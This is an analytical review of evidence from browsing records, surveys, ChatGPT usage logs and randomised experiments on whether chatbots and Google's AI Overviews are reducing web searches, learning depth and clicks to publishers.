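Differences between households explain less. Light searchers cut back after February 2025 and heavy searchers apparently did not, yet the new users whose searches fell by 39% had been making 35 a week, well above the line between the two groups. That 39% fall came when people took up ChatGPT, whereas the February 2025 result concerns the addition of web search for people who already had it. A heavy searcher could have given up many searches on first using ChatGPT and few more when it gained web access. If light searchers do account for most of the effect of web search, Google loses little by it, because they cut only a third of an already small number of searches.

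Differences between types of query probably matter most to Google, but they have the least evidence. Questions and long searches fell in 2023, as they would if people were taking them to a chatbot. The studies detected no fall in navigational searches or in the number of search ads people saw, but this doesn't show that either held steady, because a fall could have been too small or too variable to detect. None of the studies separates out commercial queries, which earn Google most of its money.

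Together, the records suggest that people who use a chatbot regularly for five months or more replace some of their searches with it. The drop in searches may be small or more than half, and self-selection could explain part of it.

### What desktop records miss

All these figures describe computers in the United States. Either the Comscore data in these studies exclude phones or the researchers did not use the phone data, and Google's lead over other search engines is largest on phones. If someone moves from a laptop to a phone and keeps searching there, the records show a drop in searches that did not happen. Missing phone data can just as easily make the estimated effect too small, because a household counted as "not yet using ChatGPT" may have the app on its phones and may already be searching less, which makes it a poor comparison for new users.

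The panel seems to miss much chatbot use. Blank and colleagues found that 16% of households had opened ChatGPT on a home computer by the end of 2024. They cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 23% of American adults said they had used it by February 2024. Comscore also identifies computers rather than people, so after one person in a household starts using ChatGPT, the data may still include another person's searches.

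The records also don't show clearly who gained the searches that Google lost. Padilla and colleagues counted Google's Bard among the chatbots, so some of the lost searches in their data may have stayed with Google. Shi and colleagues looked only at people who took up ChatGPT, who could also have started using Gemini. The method also can't detect leapfroggers, who went straight to chatbots and have no earlier search habit to measure.

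The latest of these records end in July 2025, when fewer than 8% of active households in the panel visited ChatGPT in a typical month. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google, counting only ChatGPT requests that triggered a web search.

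## Surveys and chat logs on students and other users

Surveys can reach people whom the browsing panels miss, such as those who search on phones or have asked chatbots from the start. ChatGPT's logs contain what its users type. Neither source shows directly whether people who asked a chatbot a question would otherwise have searched Google.

Students took up chatbots early. Padilla and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of American college students had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in the 2022–23 academic year, even though OpenAI released it after the year had begun.

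### School pupils

In autumn 2025 the polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its report, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day. The most common purpose was searching for information. Of all the teenagers, 57% had used a chatbot for this, compared with 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Nearly nine in ten teenage chatbot users (57 ÷ 64) had therefore searched for information with one.

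These figures count a pupil who tried it once the same as one who does it every evening. Pew also asked how much of their schoolwork pupils do this way, which gives a better idea of how dependent they are. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some, 23% did a little and 45% did none. Forty-eight percent had used a chatbot to research a topic, according to CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*. Of the tasks pupils used chatbots for, this is the one most likely to have started on Google a few years ago.

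Teens' use of chatbots for schoolwork has grown quickly, but probably less than it appears. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) compares the 54% who use them this way with 26% in 2024. The earlier figure covers only ChatGPT, so it leaves out pupils who used only other chatbots, such as Microsoft's Copilot.

Some pupils may also understate their use. Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents. Only 51% of the parents thought their child used chatbots, and another 28% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Among parents who had heard of chatbots, 82% were happy for their child to search for information with one, but only 60% approved of getting help with schoolwork. Teenagers who expect a parent to see their answers therefore have more reason to hide using chatbots for homework than for searching.

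### Undergraduates

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has published a survey of students' AI use every year since 2024. For the latest, the polling company Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95% had used AI in at least one way that academic year, up from 66% two years earlier.

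The 95% covers a wide range of uses, including correcting text with Grammarly, translating with Google Translate and reading automatic captions on YouTube. The last two are Google products. Only 56% had generated text with tools such as ChatGPT, down from 64% the year before.

HEPI also asked what students had ever done with AI when preparing assessed work. Of all students, 61% had asked an AI assistant to explain a concept, up from 36% in the 2024 survey. About half (49%) had used AI to summarise an article, and 40% had asked for research ideas. HEPI added "search the internet" to the list in this survey, and 36% chose it.

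The 36% could understate or overstate the share of students who have replaced Google. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain opportunity cost might once have asked Google, but may think of this as getting an explanation rather than searching the internet. Another student who searches on Google and reads the AI Overview could reasonably report having used AI to search the internet, despite still using Google.

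Other surveys give very different totals:

- The EDU Ledger describes a survey of American college students by the Lumina Foundation and the polling company Gallup.
- The College Fix describes a survey by the Digital Education Council, which collected more than 45,000 responses from students and teaching staff.
- Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher surveyed students at a single university, which they do not name. The blog post *Research paper* (2026) summarises their results.
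- St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) covers one American college.

| Source | Students | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and Armstrong | 1,054 in the UK, December 2025 | Any use of AI this academic year | 95% |
| The College Fix | 35 countries, 2026 | Use of AI in learning | almost 90% |
| *Research paper* | One unnamed university, spring 2026 | Generative AI at least once a week | 84% |
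| St. Olaf College | One US college, 2026 | Any use of a generative AI tool this school year | 72% |
| The EDU Ledger | Nearly 3,800 in the US, autumn 2025 | AI in coursework at least once a week | 57% |

Some of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. St. Olaf asked about generative AI tools and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples, so a student who only reads captions on YouTube would probably have answered "never". But wording can't explain all of it, because more students used AI every week at the unnamed university than had used it even once that year at St. Olaf.

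The mix of subjects may explain part of that difference. At St. Olaf, 48% of humanities students never used generative AI, compared with 21% of those in natural sciences and mathematics. Even where average use is near 90%, large groups of students may therefore have hardly changed how they work.

### Replacing Google or using both

A student can use AI every day and still search as much as ever, so it is more useful to ask people to compare the two. HEPI came close in its latest survey by asking students how they typically combine generative AI with "traditional sources", which it defined as anything that doesn't involve AI, such as web pages, textbooks, lecture notes and course materials.

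| How students typically work | Share |
|---|---|
| Mostly traditional sources, rarely AI | 13% |
| Both, but traditional sources more | 21% |
| Both equally | 29% |
| Both, but AI more | 29% |
| Mostly AI, rarely traditional sources | 8% |

Slightly more students lean towards AI (37%) than towards traditional sources (34%), but the difference is within the survey's margin of error of about 3 points. Almost four in five make substantial use of both.

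The question still doesn't measure Google use separately. Someone who leans towards AI may be using it in place of lecture notes rather than web searches, and someone who leans towards traditional sources may work from a textbook and rarely search for anything.

HEPI also asked how often students use AI to "discover and understand" traditional sources, and 53% said weekly and 18% daily. This wording combines two activities that affect Google differently. A student who asks a chatbot to find articles on the French Revolution is using it in place of Google, even if they then read the same articles, while a student who finds an article on Google and asks a chatbot to explain it is still using Google to search.

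Researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel found that students now look up physics concepts less often on Google and Wikipedia and prefer to ask AI, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые описали происходящую сейчас эволюцию поиска знаний* (2026), a news report in Russian. Physics concepts suit a chatbot well because textbooks and websites have explained them many times and the explanations rarely go out of date. The result may not extend to searches for a train time or a cheap laptop.

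Students may also have become less worried about wrong answers. In HEPI's 2025 survey, 51% said false results made them less likely to use AI for their studies, compared with 35% a year later. People who trust a chatbot's answer have less reason to check it on Google, so some of the searches that now follow a chatbot conversation could disappear.

Among ChatGPT users in general, not just students, 95% also use Google, according to *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026), which cites the web-traffic company Similarweb. People who take up ChatGPT therefore rarely leave Google altogether, but the figure doesn't show whether they use it less, since someone who has gone from 40 Google searches a week to 10 still counts toward the 95%.

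### American adults

Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% use chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 4% use them almost constantly, 12% several times a day, 8% about once a day and 25% less often.

ChatGPT is well ahead of other chatbots. In Pew's 2026 survey, 44% of adults said they use it. A year earlier, Pew asked whether people had ever used it, and 34% said yes. That figure could include people who had tried ChatGPT once and given up, so the real growth may be larger than 10 points.

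Google's Gemini came second, used by about a quarter of adults. A survey of "chatbot" use in general can't measure how many people have stayed with Google by using Gemini.

About four in ten adults said they use chatbots to search for information, which made it the most common purpose along with work. Younger adults do so much more often, mainly because more of them use chatbots in the first place. The last column of this table divides the second figure by the first:

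| Age | Use chatbots | Use them to search for information | Share of chatbot users who search with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 63% | about 50% | about 80% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 37% | 88% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 20% | 87% |

Older chatbot users are thus at least as likely as younger ones to look things up with a chatbot. If more older people start using chatbots and behave like those who already do, more people will use chatbots to search for information.

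Six in ten adults who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Another 21% of them thought it at least somewhat likely. If all of that 21% started and nobody stopped, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%. This is only a rough guide, because people are often poor at predicting their own habits.

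Chatbot use also rises with income. Among adults with upper incomes, 66% use chatbots, compared with 41% of those with lower incomes. This could matter to Google because many advertisers want to reach people with more money to spend. If chatbots eventually take over product searches, the first searches Google loses might be worth more than average.

More Americans read AI summaries in search results than use chatbots. Six in ten said they read the summaries, three in ten said they did not, and the rest weren't sure. Most of these summaries must be Google's, given its share of searches. People under 65 are much more likely than older people to read them, so Google's AI answers reach the groups most likely to use chatbots.

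The overlap makes loosely worded survey questions hard to interpret. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people are moving from search engines to AI systems that write answers. Part of their evidence is a 2025 AP-NORC poll of 1,437 American adults, in which 60% used AI to find information at least some of the time. That is about 20 points above Pew's figure for chatbots, even though the AP-NORC poll was earlier. The figure is probably higher because reading an AI Overview counts as using AI but not as using a chatbot. The 60% could therefore include people who still search only with Google.

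Survey answers also depend on what people notice and remember. People may skim a summary at the top of a results page without noticing that AI wrote it, and few could say how many searches they made last week, let alone how many they would have made without ChatGPT. Pew asked only whether people use chatbots for a given purpose and roughly how often they use them overall. Those questions are easier to answer, but they don't measure how many searches were lost.

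### What people type into ChatGPT

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used OpenAI's records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, to study ChatGPT's growth from its launch to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. They also analysed about 1.1 million conversations, the earliest from May 2024, to find out what people use it for.

A language model removed private details from the messages, and five automated classifiers then sorted the messages into categories. No researcher read them. According to Grounding Page, the researchers checked the classifiers against WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

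OpenAI has since turned this work into a regular publication called Signals. OpenAI (2026) describes three categories for the purpose of a message:

- **Asking** means seeking information or advice, such as "why do leaves turn red?"
- **Doing** means requesting a piece of work, such as "shorten this email".
- **Expressing** means neither, such as "I had a terrible day".

In a separate classification of messages by topic, Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that the share seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in a year. Writing fell from 36% to 24% during the same study, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

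The total number of messages also grew during this time, so the number seeking information grew faster than their share. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. If 24% of them were requests for information, that was about 600 million a day. Messages and Google queries are different units, so their counts are not directly comparable.

The 24% also depends on how the classifiers separate the categories. Practical guidance, which includes personalised advice and help with everyday tasks, made up another 29% of messages. It could include a question such as "how do I get red wine out of a carpet?", which many people used to ask Google. The share of messages that resemble searches could therefore be as low as about a quarter or as high as a little over half. It probably lies between the two, since much personal advice has no counterpart in a search engine.

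These results are consistent with Pew's, which are shares of users rather than shares of messages. About four in five American chatbot users look things up with a chatbot, but they also use it for many other things, so only about a quarter of ChatGPT messages are requests for information.

Tutoring alone accounts for about 10% of all messages in the logs, which leave out many students. OpenAI excludes users who have given an age under 18, so most of the school pupils in Pew's survey are probably missing. It also excludes people who have opted out of letting it train on their conversations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that the data omit the versions of ChatGPT it sells to schools and universities and therefore understate educational use.

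Later releases suggest that personal use kept growing. Chatterji and colleagues had found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages on consumer accounts continued to fall until December 2025, and that this could help OpenAI sell advertising. Personal questions include commercial ones, but the published categories do not separate these out, so they can't be used to count how many have moved from Google.

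OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) emphasises that people increasingly give ChatGPT tasks rather than questions, but asking was still the largest category outside work. Requests involving images, audio and video had grown fastest, reaching 7.8% of messages, but were still less common than practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the data to September 2026, still for personal accounts only.

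The August release also shows use spreading to new groups. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in the country ranking of messages per person in the second quarter of 2026. The share of messages from people aged 35 or over rose in almost every country over the previous year, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. The age figures cover only users who gave their age, but they suggest that students make up a shrinking share of ChatGPT's users because older people are joining. Students aren't necessarily using it less.

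OpenAI has better data on this subject than anyone else, but it chooses what to publish and benefits if ChatGPT looks widely useful. A more serious limitation is that its logs cover only what people do in ChatGPT. They contain the question about red leaves, but not what the person did next or would have done in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

### Visits to education websites

If students ask chatbots instead of searching, websites that help with coursework should be among the first to lose visitors. Padilla and colleagues tested this with the same browsing records that showed a fall in searches from the twentieth week after people started using a chatbot. They analyzed the 1,886 people in their sample whose computers had contacted education websites at least 10 times.

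The researchers counted every web address a browser contacted, including those a page loads in the background, so opening one page can add several to the count. From week 20, the weekly total for education sites was an estimated 152 lower than it would have been without the chatbot. People also used 0.52 fewer different sites each week, compared with an average of 1.29 before.

| Type of website | Weekly average before adoption | Estimated change from week 20 | Distinguishable from zero? |
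|---|---|---|---|
| All education sites | 170 | −152 | Yes |
| Learning management systems, such as Canvas | 62 | −23 | Not clearly |
| Online learning platforms, such as Cengage | 56 | −124 | Yes |
| Sites that sell subscriptions | 54 | −110 | Yes |
| Sites that sell to schools and other organisations | 126 | −125 | Yes |
| Sites that carry advertisements | 20 | −20 | No |

The estimates clearly point to a decline, but their sizes are not believable as simple falls. Online learning platforms averaged 56 contacts a week, so the average person couldn't have made 124 fewer. Because the comparison is with people who adopted later, the estimated drop can exceed the starting level if that group's use rose at the same time, or if the people driving the result had used these sites far more than average. Both are plausible because use was extremely uneven, with a median of zero contacts a week in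 Padilla and colleagues' figures. The margin of error for all education sites is correspondingly wide, from about 23 to 280 fewer contacts a week.

The school calendar could also explain part of this result. A student who started using ChatGPT in late January 2023 reached the twentieth week in mid-June, when many American students are on holiday. If early adopters were more likely than later adopters to be students, their use of education sites would have fallen more over the summer even without ChatGPT. Padilla and colleagues adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites, but these don't follow the school year closely. Their test with random adoption dates would not detect the problem either, because shuffling the dates removes any link between being a student and starting early.

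The result for learning management systems is a small warning sign of this kind. Teachers use Canvas to set and collect assignments, which ChatGPT can't do. Padilla and colleagues suggest that students may have taken fewer practice quizzes, downloaded fewer notes or finished their assignments faster. Those explanations are reasonable, but a student who has finished the course would also stop opening Canvas.

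Other sites where people look for explanations did not all show a decline. Contacts with Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 0.65 a week from an average of 0.94, although this estimate is only marginally distinguishable from zero. The study detected no change in contacts with Wikipedia, which averaged 14 a week, but it could have missed a large one because the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 a week to a rise of about 10.

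### Chegg and the two ways to lose a student

Chegg, an American subscription site that provides students with homework answers and cheap textbooks, blames Google for its decline. It has sued Google, alleging that the company extracts Chegg's content to use in AI Overviews. By Chegg's account, students still type their homework questions into Google but read the answers there instead of visiting Chegg.

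ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Students who can get free answers to homework questions and ask follow-up questions have less reason to pay for a subscription. Padilla and colleagues' results support this for subscription sites in general. Their records end in October 2023, before Google introduced AI Overviews, so AI Overviews cannot have caused the fall they measured. AI Overviews could still have contributed to later losses, and the published results do not show Chegg separately.

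Changes in teaching may have hurt such companies too. Many British universities replaced supervised exams with take-home ones during the pandemic. Stephenson and Armstrong report that some later returned to supervised exams, and that concern about AI may have encouraged more to do so. Websites with homework answers are of little use in a supervised exam, so if American colleges made similar changes, Chegg could have lost some customers who didn't replace it with anything.

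Which explanation is right matters a good deal to Google. If students went straight to ChatGPT, Google lost the searches that used to lead them to Chegg, but if they read an AI Overview, Google kept the students and only Chegg lost the visits.

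## Randomised experiments with chatbots and AI summaries

People in browsing records and surveys choose their own tools, so differences between chatbot and search users may come from the people rather than the tools. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the tools at random, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the tool. Some experiments give people the same task with either a chatbot or a search engine. Others change Google's results page and record what people do next, which gives better evidence on whether AI Overviews reduce visits to sites like Chegg.

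### Choosing a car with GPT-3.5 or Bing

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues report an early comparison, run in spring 2023, in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). They recruited 90 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them to choose vehicles for a delivery business. Each of the five tasks showed two SUVs, and the better choice had more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine built on Bing. The other used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered from its training data and could not hold a conversation.

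The researchers knew that GPT-3.5 tended to give the wrong cargo space for the Toyota 4Runner, because it mixed up the figures for the rear seats up and folded down. They included that car in every participant's last task.

| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices, last task | 93% | 47% |
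| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

GPT-3.5 saved time partly because people could give it the whole problem, whereas with Bing they had to find the measurements and do the division themselves.

On the last task, 30 of the 51 people using GPT-3.5 asked only one question. Of these, 23 received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. Most of them had pasted the question straight from the instructions. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all received accurate information and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again to check it, and the two groups rated their results as equally reliable, so the people who received wrong answers apparently didn't notice.

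In a second experiment, Spatharioti and her colleagues tried to make errors easier to notice. They had 120 people use an older model, GPT-3. For some of them, they coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. The colouring raised the share who chose correctly on the difficult task from 26% to 53%, mainly because people who saw red asked a second question to check the answer.

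The 47% in the table is a poor guide to how often chatbots mislead people now. The researchers deliberately picked a question that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and a chatbot that can search the web can look up a car's cargo space. People could still accept the first answer they get from newer models, though, because that habit depends on the user.

### Depth of learning

Students often search to understand a subject, not just to find a right answer. Stadler and colleagues asked people to research a question online with either ChatGPT or a conventional search engine. According to *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, the ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, while the search engine users engaged with the material more deeply.

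Shiri Melumad of the University of Pennsylvania and Jin Ho Yun of New Mexico State University tested the same idea on a much larger scale in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Participants learned about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from a chatbot or web links, then wrote advice for a friend. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reproduces part of the study's abstract.

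People who had used a chatbot spent less time on the topic than those who had used web search, and said they had learned less deeply. Melumad and Yun showed the participants' written advice to 1,501 other people who did not know how the writers had done their research. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025) reports that these readers found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

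The difference remained when the researchers gave both groups the same facts, as a summary or as separate links, to rule out the possibility that the chatbot had simply supplied fewer. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that it also remained when everyone used Google and only some people saw an AI Overview. Yun, quoted by NMSU, attributes the difference to ordinary search making people ask questions, compare sources and put the information together, whereas a chatbot does this for them.

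Adding links to the chatbot's answers may be a limited remedy. In a test with about 800 people, only about one in four of those given links clicked on one, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

The evidence on learning is mixed. *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a chat feature improved what people learned immediately but not what they remembered later. In a follow-up by Mayerhofer and colleagues, people who could use both search and chat answered about as accurately as people with search alone, but they were often confident in wrong answers, particularly when they had used the chat feature.

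Shallower learning from chatbots may do little to bring people back to conventional search. Someone who spends less time and feels satisfied has no obvious way of knowing what a longer search would have taught them. Google also can't claim deeper learning as an advantage over ChatGPT if its own summaries make learning shallower too.

### Tests of newer models

Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, tested a much newer model, GPT-5.3. In May and June 2026 they recruited students aged 18 to 25 at a vocational college in China, and kept 96 in the final sample. A third used ChatGPT, a third used Bing without AI features, and a third could use both. The students had 20 minutes to solve a problem about an online shop's after-sales rules, using incomplete or conflicting information, and then 10 minutes for a similar problem. The researchers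 told all the students to check their facts and tracked their eye movements.

| | ChatGPT only | Bing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 24.2 minutes | 29.1 minutes | 26.8 minutes |
| Trust, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Students who tried to check a claim against another source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Students who copied AI text directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |
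| Score on first problem | 78.3 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| Score on second problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

The ChatGPT group was again the fastest and trusted its tool most, but its scores were slightly below the Bing group's, by amounts that could be due to chance. Students with both tools did clearly better than the ChatGPT group on both problems and took less than three minutes longer.

The checking rates exaggerate the difference in habits, because students with only ChatGPT were not allowed to open outside web pages and could check an answer only by asking ChatGPT for a second source. Ordinary users can open a new tab, though they don't have a researcher telling them to check. The second problem was also a poor test of lasting knowledge, because students kept the same tools for it.

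*Althea* (2026) followed people for longer. Some participants judged whether claims were true with help from one of two chatbots, and others did their own searches. The chatbot groups were the most accurate at first, but in a second round of testing they were right 57% to 58% of the time, compared with 77% for people who had done their own searches and 49% for a control group. The chatbot users' confidence fell too, to about the control group's level.

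In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to reach the right answer after it gave them a wrong one. Those who knew more about chatbots did better.

Chatbots still saved users time with GPT-5.3, but the saving was 17%, compared with about half with GPT-3.5. The tasks were too different to tell whether the advantage is shrinking. Users still do little to check chatbots' answers. The harm from this depends on how often a model is wrong, and error rates have changed far more since 2023 than users' checking habits.

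### Why people switch and when they go back

Participants in the 2023 experiment liked GPT-3.5 because it was quick, easy to use and gave precise answers to specific questions. Selker and Wu's *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge* compared product searches using ChatGPT, Google without AI answers, or both. Even people sceptical of AI found lists of links slower and less compelling to work with.

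Some people also use chatbots when search engines do not give them an adequate answer. In *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey of 435 students in Saudi Arabia, 48% said they did this. Better search results could presumably lead people to ask some of these questions on search engines instead, but would not bring back those who switched to save time.

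People go back to links mainly when they want a source. Those who rated GPT-3.5 as less reliable complained that it gave no citations, and the red colouring led people to look again. With better models, people may want sources less, since they will see fewer errors that make them suspicious.

A realistic test has to include everything people search for, but almost all these experiments used tasks that suit a written answer. None of them required participants to log in to a bank or find a shop's website, which people do with a search engine every day.

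### Removing AI Overviews from Google

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran such a test in January and February 2026. They recruited 1,065 Americans who mainly used Google and browsed with Chrome on a computer, and had them install an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. A random draw divided them into three groups:

- For 396 people, Google worked as usual.
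- For 374 people, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- For 295 people, the extension sent every search to AI Mode.

More than 95% of the people in each of the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure, so they had little reason to behave differently because of the experiment. The extension also recorded which searches would have shown an Overview, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search with and without one.

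| | Overviews shown | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches for which Google produced an Overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click to an outside website | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **All other searches** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.05 | 0.06 |

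Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 38% (0.23 ÷ 0.61), not counting clicks on advertisements. The two groups' clicks hardly differed on searches where the extension changed nothing, so different habits are unlikely to explain the drop. Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches, so clicks across all searches fell by roughly 16%.

Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. These cut clicks from 0.60 per search to 0.32, while Overviews further down made no difference. However, Google chooses the position, so Overviews may have appeared lower in searches where people wanted a website. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12, so a publisher ranked first can still lose about half its visitors from these searches.

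The effect was larger for people over 37 and for those who felt comfortable with AI tools. Older people use chatbots less, so Google's summaries may be changing the habits of many people who don't use ChatGPT.

After the two weeks, people with and without Overviews were equally satisfied with Google, at 4.0 out of 5, and said information was equally easy to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews divert traffic from publishers without a measurable benefit to users. This is a fair reading, but the question was about Google as a whole, and more than half of people's searches would have had no Overview anyway. If a summary saves people ten seconds a few times a day, they may well not think of it when they rate Google two weeks later.

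The AI Mode group was much less satisfied, rating its experience at 2.9, and many members removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, people strongly preferred the chatbot. The mix of tasks probably explains much of the difference, because a conversation is a slow way to reach a site whose name you already know. The AI Mode group also had no choice about using it, unlike the more than one billion people who use AI Mode each month.

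Participants in the AI Mode group clicked through to outside websites 0.36 times per conversation, compared with 0.52 times per search for people using Google as usual. A conversation could include several questions, so the gap per question may be wider. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because so many people dropped out, and those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than those who left did.

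### How Pew's figures compare

Pew Research Center had already found a similar pattern in March 2025 browsing records from about 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. When there was a summary, they clicked on a link inside it in about 1% of visits.

The click rate Pew measured was therefore about 47% lower when a summary appeared. The closest figure from the experiment is the share of searches that led to at least one outside click. Overviews reduced that share from 46% to 28%, a 39% drop.

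Google, not Pew, decided which searches got a summary, and it favours questions that a short text can answer. People might have clicked less after such questions even without a summary, which would make Pew's comparison overstate how much summaries reduce clicks.

In Agarwal and Sen's data, among people who used Google as usual, 28% of searches with an Overview led to an outside click, compared with 50% of those without. Someone with only this kind of record, which is all Pew had, would have estimated that Overviews reduce clicks by 44% instead of 39%. Google's choice of which questions get an Overview could therefore explain most of the gap between the two studies. Rounding could explain the rest, since Pew's figures of 8% and 15% are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 41% to 52%.

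The two studies also report very different overall click rates, probably in part because Pew counted visits to results pages while Agarwal and Sen counted distinct searches. This difference in counting affects the click rates themselves more than the percentage difference between pages with and without a summary.

Publishers' total losses depend just as much on how often the summaries appear. Pew found one on 18% of searches in March 2025. Less than a year later, Agarwal and Sen found one on 42%. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026) sent Google 5,000 queries from real users in December 2025 and received an Overview for 51.5% of them. If publishers lose the same number of clicks to each summary, a rise from 18% to 42% of searches more than doubles their total loss.

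### Whether people search more

Google responds to such findings by saying that its AI features lead people to make more queries. If so, publishers could receive fewer clicks per search but about as many in total.

With 16% fewer clicks per search, people would need to make about 19% more searches to keep total clicks the same. American searches have grown by only 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews arrived, and some of that growth may have had other causes.

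Agarwal and Sen tested the claim directly. People who saw Overviews averaged 98 Google searches in two weeks, about five more than people who did not. The margin of error is about 17 searches either way, so Overviews could have increased searching by several per cent without the experiment detecting it.

Total clicks give clearer evidence. On searches where Google produced an Overview, people who saw it made about 16 outside clicks over the two weeks, compared with 23.5 for people who did not. Any extra searches did not make up for the loss. Google could still be right about the longer run, because people may take months to discover that they can ask longer or harder questions.

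These results are consistent with absorption, which should let Google keep its searches while its referrals fall. But the experiment included only people who used Google as their main search engine, so it left out those who had moved to ChatGPT.

### When a summary leads to a visit

Some websites could still gain despite an average loss of 38%. Zhang, Cui and Zhang's *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports signs of such gains on Reddit, a discussion site organised into communities by subject.

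Google includes Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but does not allow AI Overviews to cite them. The researchers used these communities as a comparison group. They followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and compared how the two groups changed after 15 August 2024, when Google extended Overviews from the United States to six more countries. Communities that Overviews could cite gained about 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0%, relative to the adult ones. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so most of the increase came from new participants.

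Zhang and her colleagues attribute this to the type of content. A summary can fully answer "how long does it take to boil an egg?", so the reader has no reason to open the page. People who ask "is it worth moving to Lisbon with small children?" want to read several parents' experiences and perhaps ask them questions, so a summary of such a discussion is more likely to encourage them to open it.

The researchers used a language model to sort the communities by whether a reader could get most of their value without comments or interaction. Communities built around personal experience gained 17.6 comments a day, compared with 7.7 for more factual ones. The gain in factual communities fits the explanation less neatly, but these are also forums, where people can ask about their own case.

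Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that Google's AI Overviews reduced page views by about 15% on Wikipedia, where nearly everything is factual. They compared English articles with versions of the same articles in other languages, which Overviews had presumably not affected.

Overviews can also bring attention to pages that few people would otherwise have found. Grossman and colleagues found that, for the average query, only 18% of the sources in either the Overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. A small forum on Google's third page of results may therefore be cited at the top of the first. This fits the Reddit results, in which comments rose by 56% in the second-smallest quarter of communities but by 10% in the largest.

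Comments are an imperfect measure of visits because most readers never comment. Reddit could have gained comments while losing readers who only wanted a quick fact, and advertisers pay to reach those readers too.

The comparison group is also odd, because adult communities are much smaller and have different users. Their average fell from 32.3 comments a day to 28.8, which accounts for more than a quarter of the estimated gain elsewhere. If they declined for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimate is too high. By the researchers' own test, the result for comments would no longer be statistically clear if other causes had moved the two groups apart by more than 30% of their largest drift before August 2024. Reddit's gain is therefore less certain than the loss of clicks in the browser experiment.

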